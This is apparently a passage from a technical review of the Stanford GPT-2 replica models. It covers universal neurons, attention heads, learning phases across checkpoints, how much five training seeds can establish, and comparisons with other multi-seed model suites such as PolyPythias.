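where $W_Q$ is the matrix that the head uses to make its queries and $k_{first}$ is the key of the first token. A positive score means that the neuron pushes the head's query towards that key, so the head pays more attention to the first token.

The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5 was L4.3594. The researchers deleted only its contribution to that head's input. On tokens where the neuron had been active, the head then paid less attention to the first token and its output grew, so the neuron partly switches the head off. They published five more examples of neurons that raise or lower a head's attention to the first token, three of them acting on the same head in layer 15. All six examples come from medium-a.

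Other research has confirmed that heads that attend mostly to the first token are often idle. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that attend mostly to the first token and add very little to the residual stream, except on certain trigger tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of switching off single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Switching off the heads that paid the most attention to the first token consistently made little difference to the models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

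However, attention to the first token does not identify every inactive head. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads and keep MMLU accuracy within one percentage point. The size of a head's output was the best guide, and a search based on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. A head can also be inactive because it attends to several tokens that each contribute almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests that several factors may control whether a head is active.

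These results are about attention heads. They make it more plausible that neuron L4.3594 does something useful, but they don't show how often single neurons control a head or whether the other replicas have neurons like it.

### Why are there near-duplicates?

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to do the same thing. They counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a sequence. One neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the same job, and the researchers considered five possible reasons for the waste:

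- Weight decay may favour spreading the work. One neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 2 has a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. Two neurons with lengths of 1 and 1 have the same total effect and a penalty of 4. However, the GELU is almost proportional for large inputs, so one neuron with both lengths equal to √2 would have nearly the same effect and also a penalty of 4. The incentive may be weak.
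- Dropout can reward backups, but these models apply it to the MLP's output and not to individual neurons. Two copies that write to the same entries would lose those entries together.
- Some copies may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training. This can't be true of universal neurons in general, since Nandan and colleagues found that removing them significantly raises the loss.
- The neurons may respond to the same common property but to different rare ones.
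- Several neurons may detect the same property with independent errors. Averaging two equally noisy estimates halves the variance of the error.

The researchers compared the neurons' weights to look for true copies and found very few. They see this as support for the last two explanations, in which the neurons are similar but not identical. The comparison doesn't distinguish between the two, but collecting the tokens on which two near-duplicates disagree most could help tell them apart. If those tokens have something in common, such as a topic, the neurons probably have different secondary roles, whereas disagreements with no pattern would suggest independent errors.

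## What do the checkpoints show about learning?

Each small replica has most of its universal neurons by a quarter of the way through training, and most of these stay universal. In word-prediction tests on both sizes, runs with different seeds learn in the same order, starting with how common each word is, then which words tend to follow others, and then longer phrases. These results come from a handful of studies that skipped most of the saved checkpoints. Some of the recent studies may also have run the models with the wrong attention formula, because Hugging Face's library probably ignored the layer scaling by default from June 2024 to March 2026.

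### When universal neurons appear

Nandan and colleagues compared the five small replicas at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000. They ran 5 million tokens from the Pile through each model and scored neurons by excess correlation, which is how much more strongly a neuron correlates with its best match in another run than with its best match among random mixtures. The table shows the percentage of neurons above each cut-off.

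| Training step | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, these shares amount to about 1,750 neurons per model at step 100,000 and 2,100 at step 300,000. The share grew by 0.82 percentage points over the first interval and only 0.15 over the second, although the paper describes the increase as steady. At every cut-off, the share at step 100,000 was 83–85% of the share at step 300,000.

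The paper also concludes that universal neurons emerge early, but these checkpoints can't show that. By step 100,000, a replica has processed 52 billion tokens, or about six passes through OpenWebText. At step 0, its weights are random, so there is no reason to expect its neurons to match another run's much better than random mixtures do. The share of universal neurons must therefore rise from about zero to 4.74% during the first quarter of training, but the rise could happen in the first thousand steps or much later.

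Other parts of language models form much earlier. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head attends back to the first occurrence and raises the probability of "C". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Catherine Olsson and co-workers studied in 2022. That would be steps 4,800 to 9,500 in a replica. CRFM saved 308 checkpoints before step 100,000, and repeating the neuron comparison on even ten of them would show roughly when the universal neurons appear.

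Nandan and colleagues also say that the growth is most notable in deeper layers, but the figures they cite combine all the layers and so don't support the claim.

### Why the share is higher than in the finished model

Gurnee and colleagues found that 4.16% of neurons in the finished small-a were universal at the same cut-off. The 5.71% at step 300,000 is more than a third higher. The last 100,000 steps of training probably don't explain the difference, since the share of universal neurons was still rising and the learning rate was low by then.

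Gurnee and colleagues applied the cut-off to each neuron's average over the four other runs, whereas Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of runs and averaged the four shares. A neuron with good matches in only three runs can fail the first test but count as three quarters of a neuron under the newer method, because it passes in three of the four pairs. Neurons just above the cut-off can count for less under the newer method, but more neurons fall just below the cut-off than just above it, so the share rises overall.

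The effect is probably small, because a universal neuron in medium-a usually scores nearly the same against each of the four runs. If small-a is similar, scoring by pairs would raise 4.16% to about 4.4%, a rough estimate based on how quickly the shares in the table fall.

The text used probably matters too. A neuron that responds to one token in 100,000 would be active about 1,000 times in the 100 million tokens of the older study but only 50 times in 5 million, so its correlations would be much noisier in the smaller sample. Picking the highest of 36,864 noisy correlations favours those that are high by chance. This raises the baseline less, because a mixture of thousands of neurons depends less on a few rare tokens. Nandan and colleagues also used a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and they don't mention leaving out line breaks and the marker that opens each sequence,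 which Gurnee and colleagues left out. The wrong attention formula could also have raised or lowered the share. Scoring the finished small-a both ways on the same tokens would show how much each difference contributes.

### Do the same neurons stay universal?

Training changes a neuron's weights gradually, so researchers can track a neuron through a run by its position in the model. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The share was consistently above 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two, and lowest in layers 2 to 5. It was generally higher between steps 200,000 and 300,000 than between 100,000 and 200,000.

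If neurons became universal at random at each checkpoint, only about 6% would persist, so the observed persistence is strong evidence of stability. It still allows a lot of turnover. If exactly 80% persisted, about 0.95 of the original 4.74 percentage points would stop being universal by step 200,000, and 1.77 points of newly universal neurons would be needed to reach 5.56%. Almost a third of the universal neurons at step 200,000 would then be new.

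Much of this turnover could come from small movements across the cut-off. At step 100,000, 58% of the universal neurons had excess correlations between 0.5 and 0.6, so a slight fall would disqualify many of them. Neurons that stay universal may also change function. A better test would be to correlate each neuron's activations at step 100,000 with its own at step 300,000 on the same text.

### Removing the universal neurons

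Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of chosen neurons to zero and measured the increase in loss. They also measured how much the predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{x} p_t(x)\left[\ln p_t(x) - \ln q_t(x)\right]$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $x$ at position $t$, $q_t(x)$ is the altered model's probability, and $n$ is the number of positions. The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23.

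Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss at all three checkpoints. Removing all the other neurons had very little effect. The pattern was the same at cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers also removed neurons one layer at a time, and removing the first layer's universal neurons did far more damage than removing those of any deeper layer. Removing the non-universal neurons of any single layer had a minor or negligible effect. The paper presents these results in graphs, without a table of effect sizes.

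The result for the first layer is plausible, because single-token neurons are common there and every later layer depends on the information they add.

The result for the non-universal neurons is much harder to accept. It implies that deleting about 34,800 of a model's 36,864 neurons would barely harm its performance. Weight decay should have shrunk neurons this useless to almost nothing. The deleted group also includes most of the neurons that are active on the majority of tokens. Setting those neurons to zero removes input that later layers usually receive, which should do some harm even if the neurons carry no useful information.

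The attention formula might be part of the explanation. If the models ran without the layer scaling, they may already have predicted badly, and further damage might have changed little. A working GPT-2 small model has a loss of roughly 3 on ordinary web text, but the paper reports only increases in loss, so the models' starting loss can't be compared with that figure. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because the same models were very sensitive to the removal of their universal neurons.

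It is also unclear exactly which neurons the researchers removed. The paper says small-a was the reference model, which gives four sets of universal neurons, all in small-a. But the graphs cover five models, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose the neurons in the other four.

The control group was 17 to 20 times larger than the group of universal neurons. This should have made the universal neurons look less important, so the size difference doesn't undermine the conclusion. But universal neurons also tend to have large weights, and any neurons with large weights might matter just as much. A matched control would draw the same number of non-universal neurons from each layer, with similar weights and average activations, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The experiment would also be better if it replaced each activation with its average instead of zero, as Stolfo and colleagues did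 with their entropy neurons, and reported the loss of the intact model.

### How the models' predictions change

Michaelov and colleagues studied the models' predictions rather than their neurons, to find out how much of a model's behaviour simple word statistics could explain at each stage of training. They used four small and four medium replicas, each at 19 steps between 0 and 400,000, for a total of 152 checkpoints. The full study covered 1,418 checkpoints, most of them from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It also included small models that the researchers trained on OpenWebText, some of which were not transformers.

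The main test set had 77,999 sentences from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The researchers removed any sentence that appeared in the models' training text. In each remaining sentence, they picked one word, the fifth or later, and recorded the log probability the model gave it.

They compared this with the word's **n-gram** probability, which comes from counting phrases of $n$ words in the training corpus. A 1-gram, or unigram, probability is just how common the word is. A 3-gram probability uses the two words before it. If "the kitchen" appears 60,000 times and "the kitchen table" 9,000 times, the 3-gram probability of "table" is 0.15. Most long phrases never appear in the corpus at all, in which case the researchers dropped the earliest word and multiplied the result by 0.4:

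$$\hat{p}_n(w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c(\text{previous } n-1 \text{ words, } w)}{c(\text{previous } n-1 \text{ words})} & \text{if the phrase occurs} \\[2ex] 0.4\;\hat{p}_{n-1}(w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the count. If the 4-gram probability of "table" were 0.3 and the 5-word phrase never occurred, the 5-gram estimate would be 0.12.

Their other statistic was the similarity in meaning between the word and the words before it. They calculated it with fastText, a published set of word embeddings in which words with related meanings have similar lists of numbers, by taking the cosine between the word's embedding and the average embedding of its context. "Doctor" should score higher after a sentence about a hospital than after one about a football match.

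In every kind of model, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, followed by 2-grams, 3-grams and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer phrases rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. Tyler Chang and co-workers had found in 2024 that five GPT-2 models about the size of the small replicas also matched longer and longer phrases as they trained. The pattern doesn't depend on repeated passes through the same text, because it appeared both in the Pythia models, which went through their corpus about once, and in the replicas, which went through theirs about 23 times.

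Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the model's log-probability from three statistics at once:

$$\log p \approx \beta_1 \log \hat{p}_1 + \beta_5 \log \hat{p}_5 + \beta_s\, s$$

where $s$ is the similarity in meaning, and every quantity is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This separates effects that overlap, since a common word also tends to have a high 5-gram probability. The weights $\beta$ went through three phases:

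- The weight on word frequency rose sharply from about zero, and so did the weight on similarity. The 5-gram weight dipped slightly below zero.
- The frequency weight fell while the 5-gram weight rose sharply.
- All the weights changed more slowly and began to settle.

Even late in training, word frequency kept a positive weight, so the models gave common words more probability than expected from their 5-gram counts. This bias was smaller in larger models.

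The study's headline figure is that the three statistics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. This comes from the best-fitting model near the start of training, when the frequency weight peaked. Other models' best fits were as low as 86%. The early fit is high because a model that has learned little except how common each word is will be easy to predict from word frequencies. The fit then fell sharply, although it stayed above 50% in every replica from step 40 onwards. For a trained model, it is fair to say that these statistics explain more than half of the variation between words.

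Apart from one outlying checkpoint of medium-b, the runs with different seeds were so similar that the confidence intervals were almost invisible on the graphs. Using phrase counts from the Pile instead of OpenWebText made little difference. By contrast, only a few per cent of neurons have close counterparts in other runs. Two replicas can evidently learn the same word statistics in the same order while dividing the computation differently among their neurons.

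The agreement is only in averages, though. Two models that each correlate at 0.9 with word frequency could correlate with each other at only 0.62. The researchers compared the models they trained themselves word by word and found correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even between different designs. But those models were trained on the same text in the same order, which the replicas probably weren't, and the paper gives no word-by-word comparison for the replicas.

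Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier, but the small replicas went through them before the medium ones. The paper doesn't explain this. CRFM may have used different learning rates for the two sizes, but its published log covers only the small one. The attention formula could also be the cause, since the study dates from 2025 and the error would be larger in a 24-layer model. Rerunning a few steps with the layer scaling on would show whether it is.

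### Grammar and word meaning

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the grammar of several model families through training. Its GPT-2 models are the five small replicas, since an appendix lists them by project name and gives the right corpus and number of training tokens. A table wrongly gives them 32 layers and a width of 2,560, apparently the dimensions of BioMedLM, another Stanford model that the table cites. The paper also incorrectly says that only the small models have intermediate checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints from the medium models.

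The grammar test has about 30 prompts, each with a right and a wrong ending. After "I love", for example, the researchers compared the probabilities of "books." and "book.". The full stop matters because "book" could otherwise be the start of "book clubs". As a model learns grammar, the right ending should become more probable than the wrong one.

On average over all the prompts, the replicas changed little until about 100 million tokens (step 190), improved quickly until about 10 billion (step 19,000), and then levelled off. The improvement took roughly one pass through OpenWebText. The end of this period is uncertain because the paper lists no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 12,000. It also lists 15,000 and 20,000 twice, and the duplicates may be misprints for 1,500 and 2,000.

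The researchers also report individual models' results on three prompts. All five replicas preferred "happiness" to "happy" after "Smiles indicate", but Pythia-6.9B did not. All five did badly at choosing "mine" over "my" after "This book is", as did the other models tested. On a verb prompt, small-b, small-c and small-d failed, and small-a and small-e passed.

The verb result is weak evidence, because when a model gives the two endings nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference between seeds can change which one is more likely. Michaelov and colleagues also ran the replicas on BLiMP, a much larger set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Comparing seeds on BLiMP would be far more informative.

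Shirin Abkenar and colleagues argue that models learn grammar before word meanings. For meaning, they measured how similar a word's embedding at each checkpoint is to its embedding in the finished model. In Pythia, this similarity levelled off after 100 billion tokens, compared with 1 to 10 billion for grammar, and they report the same general shape for the replicas. But the two measures aren't comparable. The grammar test measures whether a model gets grammar right, while the embedding similarity always reaches 1 at the last checkpoint because that checkpoint is the finished model. If CRFM had trained the models for longer, their word meanings would seem to mature later. An embedding can also keep changing after the model has learned to use the word correctly.

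The researchers also tried two tests of creativity. In one, the model has to pick three very different words from a list of ten, which allows 120 possible choices. At the end of training, the replicas gave the ten best choices about a twelfth of the total probability, the same as chance. In the other, the model has to find a word that links three others, such as "chair" for "rocking", "wheel" and "high", and the replicas again did poorly. This is unsurprising because CRFM trained them only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

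### Attention heads

*Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" from "Monday" or "12" from "11". It plotted the highest successor score of any head during the training of medium-c and several Pythia models, showing when this ability developed. The study predates the attention fault in Hugging Face's library. Because it covered only one replica, it can't show whether the timing depends on the seed.

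The plot follows the best score at each checkpoint, so it also can't show whether the same head does the job throughout. This is worth checking because *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that, in the Pythia models it examined, the heads doing a particular job could change during training even though the overall method stayed the same. Successor heads in those models emerged at around the same time as induction heads, after about 2 to 5 billion tokens.

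*Successor Heads* also used a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP to study how models represent numbers. In Pythia-1.4B, it found features that correspond to a number's last digit, so that 3, 13 and 23 share a feature. With the same method and settings, it found similar features in medium-c.

There doesn't seem to be a published study of when induction heads form in the replicas, although the checkpoints are well suited to one. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the heads emerge between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training, and describes Pythia as the only available family with early enough checkpoints. In the replicas, that range runs from about step 120 to step 5,700, and CRFM saved 75 checkpoints of each model within it. Studies of bias haven't used the replicas either. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate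 in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) lists the GPT-2 checkpoints as available but tests only BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words.

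## What do the replicas add to OpenAI's GPT-2, and what do later suites add to them?

The replicas can help show whether a neuron or attention head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small or medium is a regular product of training or an accident of one run, although five runs of each size give only rough answers. Researchers have rarely used them this way, and nobody seems to have repeated the best-known studies of GPT-2 small's attention heads on the replicas. Later suites offer more seeds, more sizes or a known data order, but they lack GPT-2's design and tokenizer.

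### What one run leaves open

*Successor Heads* contains a good example of the problem. The researchers tested each head using only the model's weights. For a token such as "Monday", they calculated how much a head attending to it would change the logit of each day of the week. The head passed on that token if it raised "Tuesday" the most. They did the same for numbers, months, letters and a few other sequences, and called a head a successor head if it passed on more than half of the tokens.

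Successor heads have been found in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-2 Large, whose size lies between the two, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. GPT-2 Large may have failed to develop a successor head by chance, or it may divide the job among several heads that each fall short of the cut-off. With only one run per size, we can't tell how often retraining GPT-2 Large would produce such a head, or how much the best score would vary between runs. We also can't tell from the finished weights when the heads in the other models formed.

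CRFM did not replicate GPT-2 Large, so the replicas can't settle this case. They could show how often GPT-2 small and medium develop a successor head, and the checkpoints could show when it develops.

### How much five runs can prove

Suppose each new training run has a probability $p$ of producing some component, independently of the other runs. All five runs then have it with probability $p^5$. The lowest rate that is compatible with five successes at 95% confidence is the one that would produce them only 5% of the time:

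$$p^5 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55.$$

A component that appears in all five replicas of one size could therefore be missing from almost half of all possible runs. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all with the component | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 50 | 94% |

Raising the lower limit on the true rate to 95% would take 59 runs that all have the component. If only four of the five replicas have it, the lower limit falls to 34%. If none has it, the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

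An attention head first found in OpenAI's GPT-2 small can be tested in all five small replicas, but one first found in small-a can be tested only in the other four. Excluding medium-a because of its reported fault leaves at most four tests among the medium replicas.

Five runs are still much better than one. If training produced a component only 10% of the time, all five replicas would have it in about 1 in 100,000 sets of five, so finding it in all five rules out a rare accident of training. This assumes a reliable test for the component. A small replica has 144 attention heads, and the best match among them will often resemble the target a little, so the test needs a baseline, as it does for neurons.

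Five runs also give a poor estimate of the spread of a measurement. If the values follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from five runs. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

### Do attention heads recur?

Bali and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of attention heads across seeds in February 2026. They cite CRFM's replicas but did not test them, and instead trained 1,210 models of their own. Most were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and covered 24 designs with 50 seeds each. The other ten were the size of GPT-2 small and were trained on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, about one pass through the dataset. Five of these used Adam and five used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update.

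To compare heads, they recorded each head's attention weights on 100 short prompts. For every head in a reference model, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another run, and then averaged over the other runs:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\left[\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p=1}^{100}\cos\left(A_i(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\right)\right]$$

$A_i(p)$ is the table of attention weights of head $i$ on prompt $p$, written as one long list, and $A_j^n(p)$ is the same for head $j$ of run $n$. $N$ is the number of runs. A stability of 1 means every other run has a head with exactly the same pattern.

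Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern, and most heads still matched one at a similar depth.

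A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because the researchers did not subtract a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive similarity, which can be very high if both attend mainly to the first token. For example, if two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first token and the remaining 10% on different tokens, the cosine between their patterns is 0.99, although they differ in the only part that carries much information.

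The short prompts probably raised the scores too. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so with a five-token prompt, one of the five rows in the attention matrix is identical for every head. The replicas trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and their heads may agree less on text of that length than the published scores suggest.

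Heads in the early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did. This makes a good match easier to find, since two heads in one model can match the same head in another. This difference could explain some of the dip in the middle layers.

AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, with almost no change in how well they predicted text. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Across the 12 layers of the GPT-2 small models, the correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.51 in one optimizer group and −0.82 in the other. CRFM trained the small replicas with weight decay, so they may be closer to the more stable group, but testing this would require running the same comparison on them.

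Bali and colleagues also switched off heads one at a time and found that the unstable ones tended to matter more in deeper layers, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. If this holds up, the heads that most need checking across seeds are also harder to match. Their finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads needs some caution, because they measured the residual stream differently, using centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same set of prompts and ignores rotations. A higher score on that measure doesn't prove that the residual stream is more stable than the heads.

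The researchers thought nobody had compared heads across seeds in models of this kind, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) had already tracked heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes.

Some evidence suggests that whole circuits recur across seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a model with two layers, 16 heads and no MLPs. They measured how changes in each head's weights affected the prediction of particular tokens, and drew the results as a two-dimensional map. The maps looked very similar across seeds, both during training and at the end. In earlier work on the same four models, the group also used these measurements to identify the heads of the induction circuit.

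Four successes out of four put the lower limit at only 47%, and these models have 3 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers also judged the maps largely by eye, and their drawing method distorts long distances. But the results suggest that a kind of head can recur even when the heads differ in number, position and exact attention pattern.

### Three known mechanisms to test

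Much of what researchers know about how GPT-2 works internally comes from detailed studies of OpenAI's single model. The studies of copy suppression, successor heads and the indirect-object circuit are good ones to repeat on the replicas because they specify what to look for.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head L10H7 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, making "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head did except this mechanism, the mechanism alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

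They also tested the mechanism directly on the weights. When the head attends to a token, that token should be among those it suppresses most. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten most suppressed, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. The head should also attend most strongly to whichever token the model is about to predict, and this held for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

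Both weight tests would suit the replicas because they don't depend on the layer scaling that some versions of Hugging Face's library ignored. The suppression test doesn't use attention scores, and the attention test uses only their order, which stays the same if every score in a head shrinks by the same factor. Running the tests on all 720 heads of the small replicas would show how many of the five models have a copy-suppression head and whether it usually lies in the last two layers, like both known ones in OpenAI's model. Repeating the experiment behind the 76.9% figure would need the correct formula, because it requires running the whole model.

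There doesn't seem to be a published test of copy suppression in the replicas. McDougall and colleagues give evidence that it occurs in models trained without dropout, so it isn't limited to one training recipe. But finding a similar head in a different model family doesn't show how often GPT-2's recipe produces one.

The successor-head study used only one replica, medium-c, so it can't show how often training GPT-2 medium produces such heads. The test for successor heads uses only a model's weights, so it would be easy to apply to the other nine replicas.

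The third study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), traced the circuit that OpenAI's GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If the sentence introduces John and Mary and Mary is the giver, the right next word is "John". Near the end of the circuit, three "name mover" heads copy the name to the output. The study also found backup heads that take over if the name movers are switched off.

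This study also has no known published repeat on the replicas, though one could be in the appendix of a paper on another subject. A repeat would be harder than for the other two, because the circuit involves many heads and the model compensates when some are removed. When McDougall and colleagues switched off the three name movers, the two copy-suppression heads had less copying to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. A replica could therefore do well without its name movers even if it normally relies on them. A fair comparison should measure each head's direct contribution to the difference between the logits of "John" and "Mary" as well as the effect of removing it.

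### Separating the seed from the recipe

The replicas come from separate training runs that differ from OpenAI's in more than the random seed. CRFM used different training text, added a division by the layer number to the attention scores, and trained with FP16 arithmetic, which OpenAI may not have used. The number of passes through the corpus may also differ. If a head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small had no counterpart in small-a, the cause could be the seed or any of these differences.

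A match between the replicas and OpenAI's GPT-2 is easier to interpret than a mismatch. If all five small replicas have a copy-suppression head, the head must be fairly robust to changes of seed and recipe together. If none has one, either the recipe prevents it or OpenAI's run was unusual, and we can't tell which from a single OpenAI model.

The spread among the replicas can serve as the yardstick. A researcher would calculate the same number for OpenAI's model and each of the five replicas, running every model with its own attention formula. If OpenAI's model were simply another run of the same recipe, and the values followed a bell curve, its value should fall within this range 95% of the time:

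$$\bar{x} \pm 2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 3.0\,s$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the replicas, and 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. Suppose the best copy-suppression heads in the small replicas suppressed 80%, 84%, 78%, 86% and 82% of the vocabulary (invented figures). The mean is 82%, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, and the range is 72% to 92%. The real figure for L10H7, 84.70%, would fit easily. If the replicas had instead scored 20 points lower, the range would be 52% to 72%, and OpenAI's model would lie well outside it.

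Even if all six models came from the same recipe, OpenAI's value would be higher or lower than all five replicas' a third of the time, so that result alone is not enough to show that the recipes differed. Someone who compared all 144 heads separately against the 95% range would also expect about seven to fall outside it by chance.

Attention patterns could be compared across pairs of models. Five replicas form ten pairs with one another and five with OpenAI's model. If a head's best match in the other model is equally good in both groups, there is no sign that the training recipe matters. If the replicas agree closely with each other but not with OpenAI's model, the recipe becomes the more likely explanation, and the next step would be to find which part of it is responsible.

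That step needs models that differ from the replicas in one respect at a time. The GPT-2 small runs by Bali and colleagues are a useful start because their weights are public. These runs also used OpenWebText, but apparently with 32-bit arithmetic and without the layer scaling. If their models matched OpenAI's on some property and the replicas did not, the training text would be an unlikely cause of the difference, leaving the scaling and number format as candidates. But these runs also made only about one pass through the corpus, and the Adam runs used a constant learning rate, so the comparison would narrow the possible causes without isolating one. A cleaner experiment would repeat CRFM's recipe with several seeds and leave out only the layer scaling.

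### The other suites

Several other groups have released models with multiple seeds or many checkpoints. In 2021, the same year as the replicas, Thibault Sellam and co-workers released MultiBERTs, a set of copies of BERT, the model that fills in missing words. EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, covers ten sizes with one run each. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, nine at each of five sizes, with about 7,000 new checkpoints.

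Michaelov and colleagues trained the Parc models in 18 short runs and saved 1,314 checkpoints in total. Six runs use Pythia's transformer design, and the other twelve use Mamba or RWKV, which process text without attention heads.

| Suite | Sizes | Runs per size | Checkpoints per run | Training text | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford replicas | 124M, 355M | 5 | 609 | OpenWebText, about 23 passes | Probably differs by seed |
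| MultiBERTs | BERT-base, about 110M | 25 | 28, for five runs only | Wikipedia and books | Differs by seed |
| Pythia | Ten sizes, 14M to 12B | 1 | 154 | The Pile, about one pass | Same for every size |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10, including Pythia's | 154 | The Pile, about one pass | Differs by seed and is public |
| Parc | 130M, 160M, 169M, one per design | 6 | 73 | OpenWebText, about a quarter of a pass | Same for all three designs with a given seed |

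According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 design and different random seeds, but had not published the 21 intermediate checkpoints it analysed. Each model was trained on 210 billion tokens, the same number as each Stanford replica.

The suites differ more early in training than their checkpoint counts per run suggest. A Pythia run has ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, four times as many as a replica's. In the first 10 billion tokens, a replica has 219 checkpoints and a Pythia run has 15. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, roughly when induction heads formed in the models that Olsson and co-workers studied, a replica has 48 checkpoints and a Pythia run has one. The Parc runs have many early checkpoints but stop after 4,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens.

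### What the PolyPythias show about stability

Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was largely stable, with models of the same size reaching similar accuracy on most tests whatever their seed. They also trained small classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and names, from the models' internal activations. This information developed at nearly the same points in training in every run, and its development was very similar across model sizes.

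Individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much as chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 early on, then settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test where the models pick each option equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of the questions. Two runs with the same overall score can therefore get many different questions right. Anyone comparing replicas on a benchmark should look at individual questions as well as the average.

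Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, had sudden loss spikes during training and finished with unusually low accuracy. To see how they differed, the researchers summarized every checkpoint with statistics of its weights and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, never made the usual transition to the next, and later fell back to an earlier state. These deviations began long before their scores got worse.

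Such a signal could save a lot of computing time if it let researchers stop a bad run early, but so far, predicting a run's final accuracy reliably has taken at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The evidence that the states predict performance also comes mainly from these two runs. At the other four sizes, which had no outliers, the states explained between 3% and 75% of the variation in final accuracy, compared with 99% at 410M.

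The study flagged a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. This works with ten runs but not with the five replicas, because one of $n$ values can lie at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from their mean, which is 2.8 for ten values but only 1.8 for five. However far one replica's accuracy was from the others', it would inflate the standard deviation enough to pass. It would be better to compare each replica with the mean and standard deviation of the other four, and flag it if it lies more than about 3.6 standard deviations away.

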